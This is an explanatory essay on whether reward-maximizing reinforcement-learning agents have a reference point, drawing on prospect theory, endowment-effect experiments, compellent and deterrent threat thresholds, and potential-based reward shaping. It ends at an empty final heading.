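# Do reward-maximizing agents have a reference point?

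## What is a reference point, and what does a reward-maximizing agent maximize?

A reference point is the level from which a person counts an outcome as a gain or a loss. Often it is what the person already has. If two people each end the day with six coins, the one who started with ten has lost four and the one who started with two has gained four. Economists and psychologists use the idea to explain why people ask more for an object they own than they would pay to get it, and why they tend to stay with the existing option. It also bears on threats, because a person who gives in to a demand to hand something over takes a loss, while a person who heeds a warning not to take something only forgoes a gain.

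Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward, a numerical signal. This definition doesn't involve possessions or a starting level. Whether the agent still has a reference point, and would therefore try to keep what it has under a threat, depends on how its designers define the reward.

### The decision process

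The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, described in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018). At each time step, the agent observes the state s of its environment and picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′, with a probability that depends only on s and a, and yields a reward r. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each action in each state.

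The agent tries to maximize the expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones scaled down:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to a return of 1/(1 − γ) = 10. A policy's value function gives the expected return from starting in each state and following that policy. The value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Sutton and Barto also conjecture that maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes, which is known as the reward hypothesis.

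Rewards can be positive or negative, so it is tempting to take zero for a reference point. It isn't one. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward raises the value of every state by c/(1 − γ) and changes no choice. (Where the task can end, the constant may matter, because it changes what the agent forgoes by stopping early.)

It matters more whether the reward is attached to a state or to a transition between states. A reward on a state depends only on the current state, while a reward on a transition can also depend on the previous state and the action taken there. For example, the textbook's recycling robot collects empty cans on a battery that is either high or low. It can get from low to high by driving home to recharge, for a reward of 0, or by searching until the battery dies and someone has to rescue and recharge it, for a reward of −3. Both routes end in the same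 state, so a reward on states alone could not distinguish them.

For an agent that holds h units of something, a reward on states might equal h at every step, and a reward on transitions might equal h′ − h, the change since the last step. The second resembles an account of gains and losses with the previous holdings as the reference point, but a reward written entirely in changes can express a preference that is only about where things end up. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) works out which reward structures can represent preferences over whole trajectories. If the preferences are "path-oblivious", meaning that only the start and end states count, the utility is the difference in a potential function, which assigns a number to each state.

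In a Markov decision process, the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. A designer can therefore include yesterday's holdings in today's state and let the reward depend on them, and it is still an ordinary reward on states. With a large enough state, a great many reference-dependent agents would qualify as plain reward maximizers, and there would be no point in asking whether reward maximizers have a reference point. A *world state*, by contrast, is a full description of how things are at one moment, without the history that led there.

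### Gains, losses and what people hold

Expected utility theory, the standard economic model of choice under risk, has no reference point in its usual form. As O’Donoghue and Sprenger (2018), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, explain, economists nearly always apply it to final wealth: a person with wealth w who may win or lose x evaluates u(w + x). Prospect theory, the best-known rival, attaches value to the gain or loss x itself. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the value function this form:

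v(x) = x^α for x ≥ 0, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for x < 0

They estimated it from the choices of 25 graduate students and found a median exponent of 0.88 for gains and losses alike, and a median λ of 2.25. With those numbers a gain of 10 is worth about 7.6 and a loss of 10 about −17.1. That imbalance is loss aversion, and λ measures it. The exponent below 1 has its own effect, diminishing sensitivity: a loss of 20 comes to about −31.4, less than twice as bad as a loss of 10. A coin flip between losing 20 and losing nothing then beats a certain loss of 10, by −15.7 to −17.1. (Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights. That is a separate idea, and these sums leave it out.)

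The figure of 2.25 comes from a small sample. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 percent interval from 1.820 to 2.102. People vary a lot around that average. Dean's lecture slides, *Reference Point Effects* (2022), cite a study by Chapman and colleagues in which about half of a representative US sample were tolerant of losses. Chapman and colleagues suspect that older studies relied too heavily on students.

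Loss aversion is the usual explanation for the endowment effect, in which owning something makes people ask more to give it up than they would have paid to get it. In the classic experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, which Dean summarizes, 22 of 44 subjects received mugs. Because the mugs were assigned at random, about 11 should have changed hands, but in four rounds of trading only 4, 1, 2 and 2 did. The median owner wanted $5.25 and the median buyer offered $2.75.

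O'Donoghue and Sprenger show how loss aversion would produce such a gap. Suppose a mug is intrinsically worth $6 to someone. Suppose also that gaining a mug or money adds satisfaction equal to its intrinsic worth, while losing it subtracts twice that amount (λ = 2). An owner then sells at $9 or more, and a buyer pays at most $4. A "chooser", who owns no mug and picks between a mug and a sum of money as a gift, switches to the money at $6. In experiments, choosers valued mugs only slightly more than buyers did, which some researchers read as a sign that people feel little loss aversion over money they spend. Researchers also dispute the effect itself. Dean cites Plott and Zeiler as reporting that the gap disappears once subjects have had practice and proper incentives, and Isoni, Loomes and Sugden as finding that, in the same data, it survives for lottery tickets but not for mugs.

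Status quo bias is the tendency to choose an option more often because it is the current one or the default. For example, employees are more likely to join a retirement plan when their firm enrolls them automatically. In *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, Masatlioglu and Ok (2013) prove that this bias and the endowment effect are separate phenomena, though many writers treat them as one with a single cause.

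The model has two parts. A utility function U ranks all the options regardless of what the person holds, and a constraint set Q(x) contains the options that a person who starts from x is willing to consider. A person with no endowment picks the option with the highest U, while a person endowed with x picks the option with the highest U in Q(x). The endowed person may therefore pass over a better option outside Q(x), which produces the status quo bias. A mug's fair price is the sum of money that U ranks equal to it. The person's buying and selling prices for the mug are equal if and only if Q allows the swap at the fair price in both directions. Q can allow those two swaps and still forbid others.

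Suppose a woman values each mug at $5 and will never part with more than one at a time. She will pay up to $5 for a single mug and sell one for $5, so she shows no endowment effect for one mug. But if she owns two, she refuses $12 for the pair, although she would choose $12 over two mugs if she had neither. Masatlioglu and Ok point out that a price gap can reappear for such larger trades. The lack of an endowment effect for one mug also depends on using their weaker axiom of status quo bias. The stronger axiom breaks every tie in favor of what the person holds, which rules out a trade at exactly $5 and restores the endowment effect.

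Owning something can also make a loss-averse agent less inclined to keep it. Masatlioglu and Ok take an agent with λ = 2 for both mugs and money and an exponent of 0.8 on money. Starting from nothing, it prefers a mug and $100 (1 + 100^0.8 ≈ 40.8) to $103 and no mug (103^0.8 ≈ 40.76). Once it owns the mug and the $100, it prefers to switch, because losing the mug subtracts 2 from its utility and the extra $3, now counted as a separate gain, adds 3^0.8 ≈ 2.4. Diminishing sensitivity outweighs loss aversion here. An agent's reluctance to give up what it has is therefore poor evidence of loss aversion.

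### How to tell whether an agent has a reference point

Dean lists transaction costs and quirks of perception, as well as loss aversion, as possible causes of keeping what one has. The neutral term *status-quo-like behavior* covers all these cases, whether or not the agent has a reference point.

An agent's formula can also include a reference level that has no effect on its choices. O'Donoghue and Sprenger note that in one common model, if gains and losses weigh the same (λ = 1), the reference term only subtracts the same constant from every option, so the person chooses exactly as if it were absent. Here, a reference point means a level that can change the agent's choice when nothing else changes.

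We can therefore test for a reference point by holding fixed the present world state and every available future with its probability, and varying only the history or the label of what counts as "held". If the agent's choice changes even once, it has a reference point. A single unchanged choice is little evidence that it lacks one, because the options may have been too far apart for a reference point to change the choice.

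One experiment in Dean's slides comes close. The first group of subjects received 3,500 Agoras, a small Israeli coin, and then chose between 500 more for certain and a coin flip between 1,500 more and 500 less. The second group received nothing in advance and chose between 4,000 for certain and a coin flip between 5,000 and 3,000. The possible totals were identical, but 38 percent of the first group took the gamble, compared with 54 percent of the second. One could object that the first group already had the money in hand, so the present state differed as well. With a simulated agent, the experimenter can restore exactly the same state and change only the record of how it came about.

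Dean's candidates for the reference point are what one has now, what one would get by doing nothing, and what one expects. Some AI researchers subtract a term called an impact penalty from reward to discourage side effects, and the options for its baseline are similar.

### Two threats with the same outcomes

A compellent threat is meant to make the target do something, and a deterrent threat is meant to keep the target from doing something. *Deterrence, Compellence, and Prospect Theory* (2004) reports a conventional view that deterrence takes less coercive effort than compellence, and notes that expected utility theory contradicts this view.

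In the compellent version of a simple numerical example, an agent holds 10 units, and someone tells it to hand over 4. If it refuses, it loses 7 with probability p. In the deterrent version, the agent holds 6 and could take 4 more. If it takes them, it loses 7 with probability p. Each version has a single step, and the agent knows p.

| | Compellent threat | Deterrent threat |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings at the start | 10 | 6 |
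| Agent yields | 6 (change of −4) | 6 (no change) |
| Agent defies, no punishment | 10 (no change) | 10 (change of +4) |
| Agent defies, punishment follows | 3 (change of −7) | 3 (change of −3) |
| Doing nothing amounts to | defying | yielding |

In both versions, an agent that yields ends with 6, and one that defies ends with 10 or 3. The change from the starting level differs between the versions in every row, and doing nothing means something different in each version.

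The *yielding threshold* is the lowest probability of punishment at which the agent gives in. An agent with a threshold of 0.2 gives in to fairly weak threats, and one with a threshold of 0.9 holds out until punishment is nearly certain. If an agent's threshold is higher in the compellent version, a threat must be more credible to make it give up 4 units than to stop it from taking the same 4.

Such a gap would suggest a reference point, but it would not pass the strict test because the two versions start from different world states. In a revised set-up that fixes this, the agent has 6 units in its account and a box holds another 4. The agent can leave the box alone and end with 6, or take the contents and end with 10, or 3 if it is punished. In one run, the 4 units came out of the agent's own account a moment ago. In the other, a stranger put them in the box. The present state, the possible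 actions and the odds are the same in both runs, so an agent whose threshold still differs between them has a reference point.

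## Does an agent that values only world states treat what it holds as special?

An agent that values only world states does not treat what it holds as special, provided that the states leave out history. It assigns a number to each state and picks the action with the highest expected number. What the agent held beforehand does not affect the number it assigns to a state. Most of the disagreement is over what may count as a state.

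### The argument from resulting states

The first premise is that the agent cares about an action only for the world states it may lead to and how likely each one is. The second is that a world state contains no history, so an agent with 6 units is in the same state whether it had 10 yesterday or 2. If both premises hold, two choices that offer the same states with the same probabilities are really one choice, and the agent must decide them alike. Its starting level can matter only by changing which states it can reach or how likely they are. (That leaves room for an agent to guard its holdings for the sake of what comes later, for example if running out would end its task for good.)

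In the example of the two threats, the starting level changes neither. Let u(x) be the utility of ending with x units. Yielding is worth u(6) in both versions, and defying is worth (1 − p)u(10) + p·u(3). The agent gives in once p reaches

p* = [u(10) − u(6)] / [u(10) − u(3)]

If every unit is worth the same, the threshold is 4/7, or about 0.57, for both the compellent and the deterrent threat. A more cautious agent with u(x) = ln(x) gives in at about 0.42, again for both. Changing the utility function moves the threshold by the same amount for both threats.

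The argument doesn't require expected utility. In *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, Safra and Segal (2006) treat the idea that people judge actions by their possible final wealth as a separate hypothesis, which is also common outside expected utility theory. An agent that treated a probability of 0.5 as if it were 0.4 would violate expected utility theory, but it would still have a single threshold for both threats, because it would be distorting the same probabilities of the same states.

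The argument works only if the two versions lead to the same world states. A world state is a full description of the world, but the example lists only the agent's holdings. If the agent yields to the compellent threat, the threatener gets 4 units, whereas those units stay where they were if it yields to the deterrent threat. An agent that minds the threatener getting richer therefore has a reason to resist the compellent threat more, even without a reference point.

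Effort can have the same result. Suppose that any action uses up half a unit and doing nothing uses up none. Handing over the 4 units then leaves the agent with 5.5, and the compellent threshold rises to 4.5/7, about 0.64. Taking 4 units leaves the agent with 9.5 or 2.5, and the deterrent threshold falls to 0.50.

### What loss aversion does to the thresholds

An agent might instead measure gains and losses from what it holds at the start, weighing losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) and valuing each linearly. Under the compellent threat, it chooses between a certain loss of 4, which it values at −8, and a probability p of losing 7, which it values at −14p. It gives in when p exceeds 8/14, which is again about 0.57. Under the deterrent threat, it chooses between no change and a gamble that gains 4 with probability 1 − p and loses 3 with probability p. It values the gamble at 4(1 − p)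 − 6p, so it gives in when p exceeds 0.40.

| Agent | Compellent threshold | Deterrent threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Linear utility over states | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Logarithmic utility over states | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Linear utility, each action costs 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Loss-averse, λ = 2, no curvature | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Loss-averse, λ = 2.25, exponent 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.36 |

The gap appears, and all of it comes from the deterrent threat, where the threshold is 4/(4 + 3λ). This threshold falls as λ rises, so loss aversion makes the agent easier to deter from taking things. Loss aversion alone doesn't make the agent try any harder to keep its 10 units than an agent with linear utility would. Under the compellent threat, no action leads to a gain, so λ multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

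The stubbornness comes from curvature, which Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) treat as separate from loss aversion. With an exponent of 0.88 and λ = 2.25, and leaving out probability weighting, the compellent threshold is (4/7)^0.88, or about 0.61. A loss of 4 is now more than four-sevenths as bad as a loss of 7, so the agent is more willing to gamble on losing nothing. The deterrent threshold drops to about 0.36. Both figures are for a single step. Over many steps, the agent may recover some losses, which complicates a reward that weighs losses more than gains.

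*Deterrence, Compellence, and Prospect Theory* argues that expected utility theory contradicts the conventional view that deterrence is easier than compellence, unless some outside factor systematically affects the two kinds of threat unequally. The table's cost of acting is such a factor. Prospect theory can explain the difference without an outside factor because it values outcomes asymmetrically.

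The same article draws on experiments in which getting compliance took less effort than expected for deterrence and more for compellence. The loss-averse agent with curvature fits both findings, while the one without curvature fits only the finding about deterrence. The experiments also suggest that the relative effort falls as the demands and the threatened costs grow, substantially for deterrence and slightly for compellence. The simple formula used here doesn't predict this, because doubling every amount in the example leaves both thresholds unchanged. Berejikian (2002) reworked three standard deterrence games with prospect theory in *A Cognitive Theory of Deterrence* and also found causes of failure that go against the conventional understanding.

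### An owner is richer than a buyer

An agent without a reference point can still have a small gap between its buying and selling prices. Consider an agent with 100 in money whose utility is ln(money), plus 0.1 if it owns a certain object. If it doesn't own the object, it will buy at any price b for which ln(100 − b) + 0.1 is at least ln(100), so it pays at most 9.52. If it already owns the object, it will sell at any price s for which ln(100 + s) is at least ln(100) + 0.1, so it accepts no less than 10.52.

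The owner has the same money as the buyer plus the object, so it is richer, and an extra coin is worth less to a richer agent. It therefore takes more coins to compensate it for losing the object. If the buyer starts with another 10.52 in money, it will pay exactly 10.52 for the object. This is consistent with the argument from resulting states, because the buyer and the owner were choosing between different pairs of states.

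The gap can also be large. If the object adds 1 to utility instead of 0.1, the same agent pays at most 63.21 and sells for no less than 171.83. Wealth limits what the agent can offer as a buyer but not what it can ask as an owner. *Value and Outcome Uncertainty as Explanations for the WTA vs WTP Disparity* lists this income effect among the explanations from consumer theory, along with a lack of substitutes for the good. The economist Michael Hanemann argued in 1991 that when nothing else can replace a good, buying and selling prices may diverge even if the income effect is modest.

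Wealth hardly affects the gap between a person's buying and selling prices for a mug. Someone with $10,000 and logarithmic utility who valued a mug at about $5 would have prices a quarter of a cent apart, while the median prices in the classic experiment were $2.50 apart. *What Can I Get For It?* (2014) reports that selling prices are usually at least twice buying prices and that there is no agreed explanation. According to *Experimental Evidence on the Divergence Between Measures of...*, studies by Knetsch and by Bateman and colleagues removed the income and substitution effects entirely and still found a gap.

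Comparing sellers with choosers, who get either the object or money as a gift, is a sharper test. A chooser who starts with 100 in money ends up with either 100 and the object or more money and no object. A seller chooses between the same states, so an agent that values only states must name the same price in both roles, here 10.52. Wealth effects therefore can't explain the mug experiments, in which choosers' prices were close to buyers'.

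### Must the outcomes be final wealth?

The first premise is doubtful as a description of people. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) considered it psychologically unrealistic because people normally think of fairly small outcomes as gains and losses, not as states of wealth. Economists also disagree about whether expected utility theory includes the premise, a dispute that grew out of a paradox Matthew Rabin published in 2000.

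Suppose someone would turn down a 50-50 bet between winning 110 coins and losing 100 at any level of wealth above 100, and that extra money never becomes more valuable to them as wealth grows. Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, show what this implies if the person maximizes the expected utility of final wealth. To refuse the bet everywhere, the value of an extra coin must fall to at most 100/110 of its previous value with every further 210 coins of wealth. These reductions compound, so even an infinite gain is worth no more than 2,310 coins at their present value. A loss of 1,680 coins outweighs that gain, because coins become more valuable as wealth falls. The person must therefore refuse a 50-50 bet between losing 1,680 coins and winning any sum, however large.

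Rabin and Richard Thaler concluded that expected utility theory was implausible. Cox and Sadiraj answer that the paradox applies to only one version of the theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern preferences between gambles over "prizes" and don't specify what the prizes are. They might be amounts of final wealth or amounts of income, meaning changes in wealth, as is standard in auction theory. Cox and Sadiraj give an example of a utility function for income, which is 0.9y + 0.1 for incomes y below 1 and y^0.9 from there up. An agent with this function refuses to risk 100 to gain 110 at every level of wealth, because it would need a gain of about 149 to accept. Yet it will risk 1,680 to gain 3,412, which is sensible.

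In the example of the two threats, this agent has a compellent threshold of about 0.571 and a slightly lower deterrent threshold of about 0.556. Cox and Sadiraj also note that loss aversion is consistent with the expected utility of income if the utility function has a kink at zero. The agent with λ = 2 and no curvature, whose thresholds are 0.57 and 0.40, then counts as an expected utility maximizer. So if one accepts their usage, the claim that deterrence is easier contradicts only the version of expected utility theory that uses final states.

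Rubinstein, in *Comments on the Risk and Time Preferences in Economics*, takes much the same view and wonders whether a final consequence exists, given that most people care about events after their death. In *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist* (2006), he complains that standard textbooks are vague about whether "money" is a flow or a final stock. But he also points out that if an agent's preferences aren't defined over final wealth, they can shift as its position changes. In his example, a person with nothing prefers an even chance of 990 or 1,011 to a certain 1,000, but once he has 1,000, he refuses to risk 10 to win 11. If he receives the 1,000 first and then gets a last chance to drop the bet, his preferences alone don't determine what he will do.

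The loss-averse agent with λ = 2 has the same problem, and a threatener could exploit it. Suppose the probability of punishment is 0.5 and the agent's reference point moves at once to whatever it holds. If the agent has 10 units, it refuses a demand for 4, because 0.5 is below its threshold of 0.57. If the threatener instead moves the 4 units into a box and threatens to punish the agent for taking them back, the agent leaves them there, because 0.5 is above its new threshold of 0.40. An agent with linear utility over states would defy the threatener both times.

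Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2017), in *Resolving Rabin's Paradox*, answer the argument about prizes with a formal definition. They describe an outcome with two numbers, a reference point θ and a change α, so that final wealth is α + θ. Preferences are reference-independent if they depend only on this sum. By that standard, the utility of income is reference-dependent. Bleichrodt and colleagues agree with Cox and Sadiraj that the utility of income explains Rabin's paradox, but they object to calling it expected utility, which they regard as an economic theory of rational decisions about money and not just a mathematical form.

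They also ran an experiment with 77 students in Rotterdam. In one question, the students would get €11 and then choose between keeping it and taking a gamble to win €11 or lose €10. In the other, they would get €1 and then choose between €10 for certain and a gamble on €21 or nothing. Both questions offer €11 for certain or a gamble on €22 or €1, at odds close to even. In the question with a possible loss, 78 percent of students chose the safe option, compared with 62 percent in the other. The students had none of this money yet when they chose, so the experiment avoids the objection that one group was already richer. The difference is modest, though, and only just significant (p = 0.04).

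The two sides hardly disagree about behavior. Both accept that someone who values changes can make different choices between the same final amounts. For the question about AI agents, the definition by Bleichrodt and colleagues is more useful than the label "expected utility maximizer" because it separates agents that can have a gap between the two thresholds from agents that can't.

### Writing the past into the state

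Cox and Sadiraj propose one more kind of prize, a pair made up of starting wealth and income, which they keep separate and don't add together. A designer can do the same with an agent's state. Let the state record both the current holdings h and the level r that the agent held at the start, and let the utility be

U(h, r) = h − r if h ≥ r, and −2(r − h) if h < r

This agent maximizes an expected utility over its states, yet it is exactly the loss-averse agent with λ = 2.

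This is a serious objection to the claim in its loose form. Saying that an agent "maximizes a utility over states" puts no limit on what it does until someone specifies what a state contains. *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, a forum post about AI systems that accept being shut down, cites Rohin Shah's extreme case, in which an agent with preferences over entire histories of the universe can behave in any way and still be acting optimally. The post also borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a restaurant customer keeps paying a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one and another cent to swap back. This is self-defeating if the customer cares about the pizza, but it may be worth the money if the customer enjoys making the waiter run back and forth.

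The same reasoning applies to the agent that leaves its 4 units in the box. If it cares about how many units it ends up with, the threatener has exploited it. If it cares about avoiding losses from its current position for their own sake, it has made no mistake. A money pump or a trick like the one with the box therefore can't prove that an agent ought to have no reference point, because the proof would have to assume that only the final holdings matter, which is the point in dispute.

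AI agents may care about more than future states. The post argues that an agent could want both many paperclips in the end and humans to remain in control along the way, which no ranking of end states can express. A commenter adds that earlier technical papers on shutdown defined utilities over histories.

Despite the objection, a narrower claim still holds, which is that an agent has no reference point if its utility depends only on the world state and not on the history. An experimenter can check whether such an agent has the same threshold for both threats, sets the same price as seller and as chooser, and behaves the same way whether the 4 units in the box came from its own account or from a stranger. This check works even if r is formally part of the state, because the experimenter can still change r and keep everything else the same.

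The past leaves traces in the present, such as ledgers and the agent's own memory, and a full description of the world arguably includes them. The claim must then be that the agent's utility ignores such records except where they affect what happens next. An agent can also care about the past without counting gains and losses. For example, an agent that respects property might take back its own 4 units but leave a stranger's alone. To show that the agent has a reference point rather than a sense of ownership, the experimenter would have to keep the owner the same and change only the level from which the agent measures gains and losses.

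Too much freedom in choosing r is also a problem, because prospect theory is practically unfalsifiable unless it specifies where the reference point comes from, as Heffetz and List (2011) observe in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*. They tested Kőszegi and Rabin's proposal that it comes from people's recent expectations. In their first experiment, a coin flip assigned either a mug or a pen to each of 102 subjects. Some had a 99 percent chance of having to take the assigned item, and the others had a 99 percent chance of being free to choose. If expectations set the reference point, the subjects who were nearly certain of getting their assigned item should have picked it more often than the others when asked. They didn't, and Heffetz and List found no effect of expectations in a second experiment with 434 subjects either.

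Heffetz and List report that Ericson and Fuster got a different result. Ericson and Fuster's subjects owned a mug and had either a 10 or a 90 percent chance of being allowed to trade it for a pen. In the 10 percent group, 77 percent chose to keep the mug, compared with 44 percent in the 90 percent group. So researchers haven't settled what r is, even for people trading mugs. When a designer writes an agent's reward by hand, anyone with the code can at least check whether it refers to past holdings, and which ones.

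## When is a reward for changes only a reward for states in another form?

When gains and losses count equally, rewarding an agent for changes doesn't give it a reference point, because the comparison with the previous step doesn't affect its choices. The agent acts as if it had an ordinary reward on states. With a small correction for discounting, the reward for changes has no effect on its choices.

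### Adding up the changes

Let Φ be a function that assigns a number to each world state, such as the agent's holdings, and let the reward at every step be Φ(next) − Φ(current). If Φ₀ is the value at the start and Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on are the values of later states, the return is

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(Φ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(Φ₃ − Φ₂) + …

Every later state appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and with a minus sign and one more factor of γ when it moves on. Collecting the two terms for each state gives

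(1 − γ)(Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + γ²Φ₃ + …) − Φ₀

The long bracket is the return of an agent that simply receives Φ for each state it enters. The factor 1 − γ is a positive constant, and nothing the agent does can alter Φ₀. So the reward for changes ranks all policies exactly as the reward on states does. (If the task ends, the final state counts in full and not just by 1 − γ, but this is still a reward on states.)

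Suppose an agent is rewarded for changes in its holdings, with γ = 0.9, and its holdings drop from 10 to 6 and then return to 10 for good. The changes are −4 and +4, but the second is worth only 3.6 because it comes a step later. The total is therefore −0.4, compared with 0 if the agent had kept all 10 units. An agent that instead receives 0.1 per unit at every step also loses 0.4, because it goes without 4 units for one step. This is not loss aversion, because losses have no extra weight. If holdings rise from 6 to 10 and fall back again, the total is +0.4.

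Suppose holdings stay where the threat leaves them. For an agent rewarded for changes, yielding to the compellent threat is worth −4 and defying it is worth −7p. Under the deterrent threat, yielding is worth 0 and defying is worth 4 − 7p. The agent therefore defies either threat when p is below 4/7, as would an agent with linear utility over states. In the version with the box, an agent whose own 4 units have just gone into the box has already received −4, which no action can undo. Taking the contents earns +4 whether they came from its own account or from a stranger.

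### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add a bonus for progress to help an agent learn a task whose real reward comes only at the end. A careless bonus can change what the agent ought to do, as when one sent a simulated bicycle in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that can't:

F = γΦ(next) − Φ(current)

They called Φ a potential, and the method is known as potential-based shaping. They proved that adding F to any reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential and however the environment behaves. This holds even if the potential does not reflect which states are good, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out.

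The proof is a telescoping sum. Over T steps, the shaping terms add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + … + γ^(T−1)(γΦ_T − Φ_(T−1)) = γ^T·Φ_T − Φ₀

The γΦ₁ in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ₁ from the second, and the same happens at every later step, leaving only γ^T·Φ_T − Φ₀. If the task never ends and Φ is bounded, γ^T·Φ_T shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ₀ for every policy. Subtracting the same number from every policy's return can't change which policy is best, and Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that it can't change the order of the others either. If the starting state is random, the number subtracted is the average potential of the possible starting states.

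With holdings as the potential and γ = 0.9, the first two steps look like this:

| Holdings | Total reward for plain changes | Total shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 10 | −4 + 0.9 × 4 = −0.4 | −4.6 + 0.9 × 3 = −1.9 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 0 + 0 = 0 | −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9 |
| 10, 6, 6 | −4 + 0 = −4 | −4.6 + 0.9 × (−0.6) = −5.14 |

The first two paths have the same start, end and length, so their shaping totals are equal. An agent gains nothing by making a round trip, even though the shaping rewards along it don't add up to zero.

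The third path looks much worse only because the comparison covers just two steps. After the handover, an agent with 6 units receives −0.6 per step, while one that keeps 10 units receives −1. Over an endless task, the discounted total is −10 in both cases, including the −4.6 for the handover itself. If the shaping term were its only reward, the agent would be indifferent between keeping its 10 units and permanently giving up 4 of them.

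The plain change is the shaping term without the γ. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) split the shaping term into the plain change and a remainder, (γ − 1)Φ(next). The plain change therefore equals the shaping term plus (1 − γ)Φ(next). Since the shaping term has no effect on choice, the agent's choices depend only on (1 − γ)Φ(next), which is a reward for states. This is a second proof of the identity above.

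Rewards used in practice often omit γ. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that the rewards it had language models write don't enforce the discount correction, so they aren't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. If the missing factor is the only fault, the agent gains an unintended preference for states with high Φ, but no reference point. Whether the omission matters also depends on what the agent maximizes. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) considers agents that maximize their average reward per step, without discounting. For them, rewarding the change in Φ without γ is harmless, because Φ_T − Φ₀ stays bounded while the number of steps grows.

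### What the theorem requires

The term γ^T·Φ_T has to vanish or at least be the same for every policy. It may do neither if the potential is unbounded. Suppose an agent can let its 10 units grow by a ninth at each step. With γ = 0.9, growth exactly offsets discounting, so every shaping reward is 0. An agent that stays at 10 units gets −10 in total, so the shaping term favors growth.

In tasks that end, the potential must also be zero wherever an episode ends, so that the last step takes back any potential the agent has accumulated. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows what can go wrong otherwise, using an example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second, but with shaping it compares 1,000γ with 100 + 10γ and chooses the first whenever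 γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10.

Breaking this rule changes the agent's choices without giving it a reference point. If each threat is a one-step episode and the potential of the final holdings is not set to zero, the shaping reward is 0.9 times the final holdings, minus the starting holdings. The agent then cares about how much it ends up with and has a threshold of 4/7 for both threats. If the final potential is set to zero, the total reward is the negative of the starting holdings whatever the agent does, so the agent is indifferent.

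Because the potential is set to zero when an episode ends, a single reward can seem to favor a bad action, so we can't infer an agent's preferences from the size or sign of one reward. In a grid task studied by Khabibullaev and Dandekar, the potential is minus the remaining distance to the goal, as a fraction of the starting distance. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava, which ends the episode, earns a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step toward the goal earns about 0.12. But the discounted shaping rewards over a whole episode add up to 1 whether the agent reaches the goal or dies, and the agent gets the real reward only at the goal. Stepping into the lava is therefore never the best choice, although the shaping reward for it can still affect how the agent learns.

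The same rule explains why adding a constant c to every reward can matter in a task that ends. Müller and Kudenko point out that the constant is a shaping term with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. That potential would have to drop to zero at the end of an episode, and a plain constant doesn't account for the drop.

### Potentials that change or remember

A designer may want to revise the potential while the agent is acting. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews a theorem by Devlin and Kudenko that allows this, as long as each shaping term uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new potential for the state it enters. The sum then telescopes as before.

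Suppose the potential is 1 per unit at the start and 2 per unit from the next step on. If each end of a step is correctly valued at the potential for its own time, the paths 10, 6, 10 and 10, 10, 10 both total 6.2. If the designer instead uses one potential for both ends of each step, and switches between steps, the first path totals 0.8 and the second −2.8. The agent then does better by giving up 4 units just before the switch and taking them back afterwards. This behavior still comes from a reward on states, because the extra term in the total depends only on what the agent holds at the switch.

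A potential can also depend on history. For example, Φ in the shaping term can be the loss-averse value function with λ = 2, which measures gains and losses from the agent's starting level. Its value at the start is zero, so in an endless task the shaping rewards add up to zero for every policy. The reference level and the heavier weight on losses therefore have no effect on what the agent chooses.

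With the same Φ, a plain reward for changes does have an effect. By the identity, it amounts to a reward on states that record the starting level, and the agent's thresholds are again 0.57 and 0.40. But the reference point was already in Φ before any differences were taken. Before concluding that a reward for changes has no reference point, one must check that Φ depends only on the world state.

Bahrpeyma cautions that if a potential depends on the learner itself, for example on its current value estimates, the guarantee may hold only for a larger process that includes the learner's internal state. In that case, the guarantee doesn't ensure that the best policies in the original environment stay the same.

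Infinite histories cause another difficulty. *Utility versus reward function: partial equivalence*, a forum post, constructs a reward from successive expected values of a utility over histories, assuming the agent follows some fixed policy from then on. Maximizing this reward often leads to the same policies as maximizing the utility, but not always. Suppose the utility is 1 if the agent chooses action a forever and 0 if it ever chooses b, and the fixed policy always chooses b. The expected utility is then 0 at every step, so the reward is always 0, even for an agent that chooses a forever and so achieves a utility of 1.

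### Shaping as a gradient

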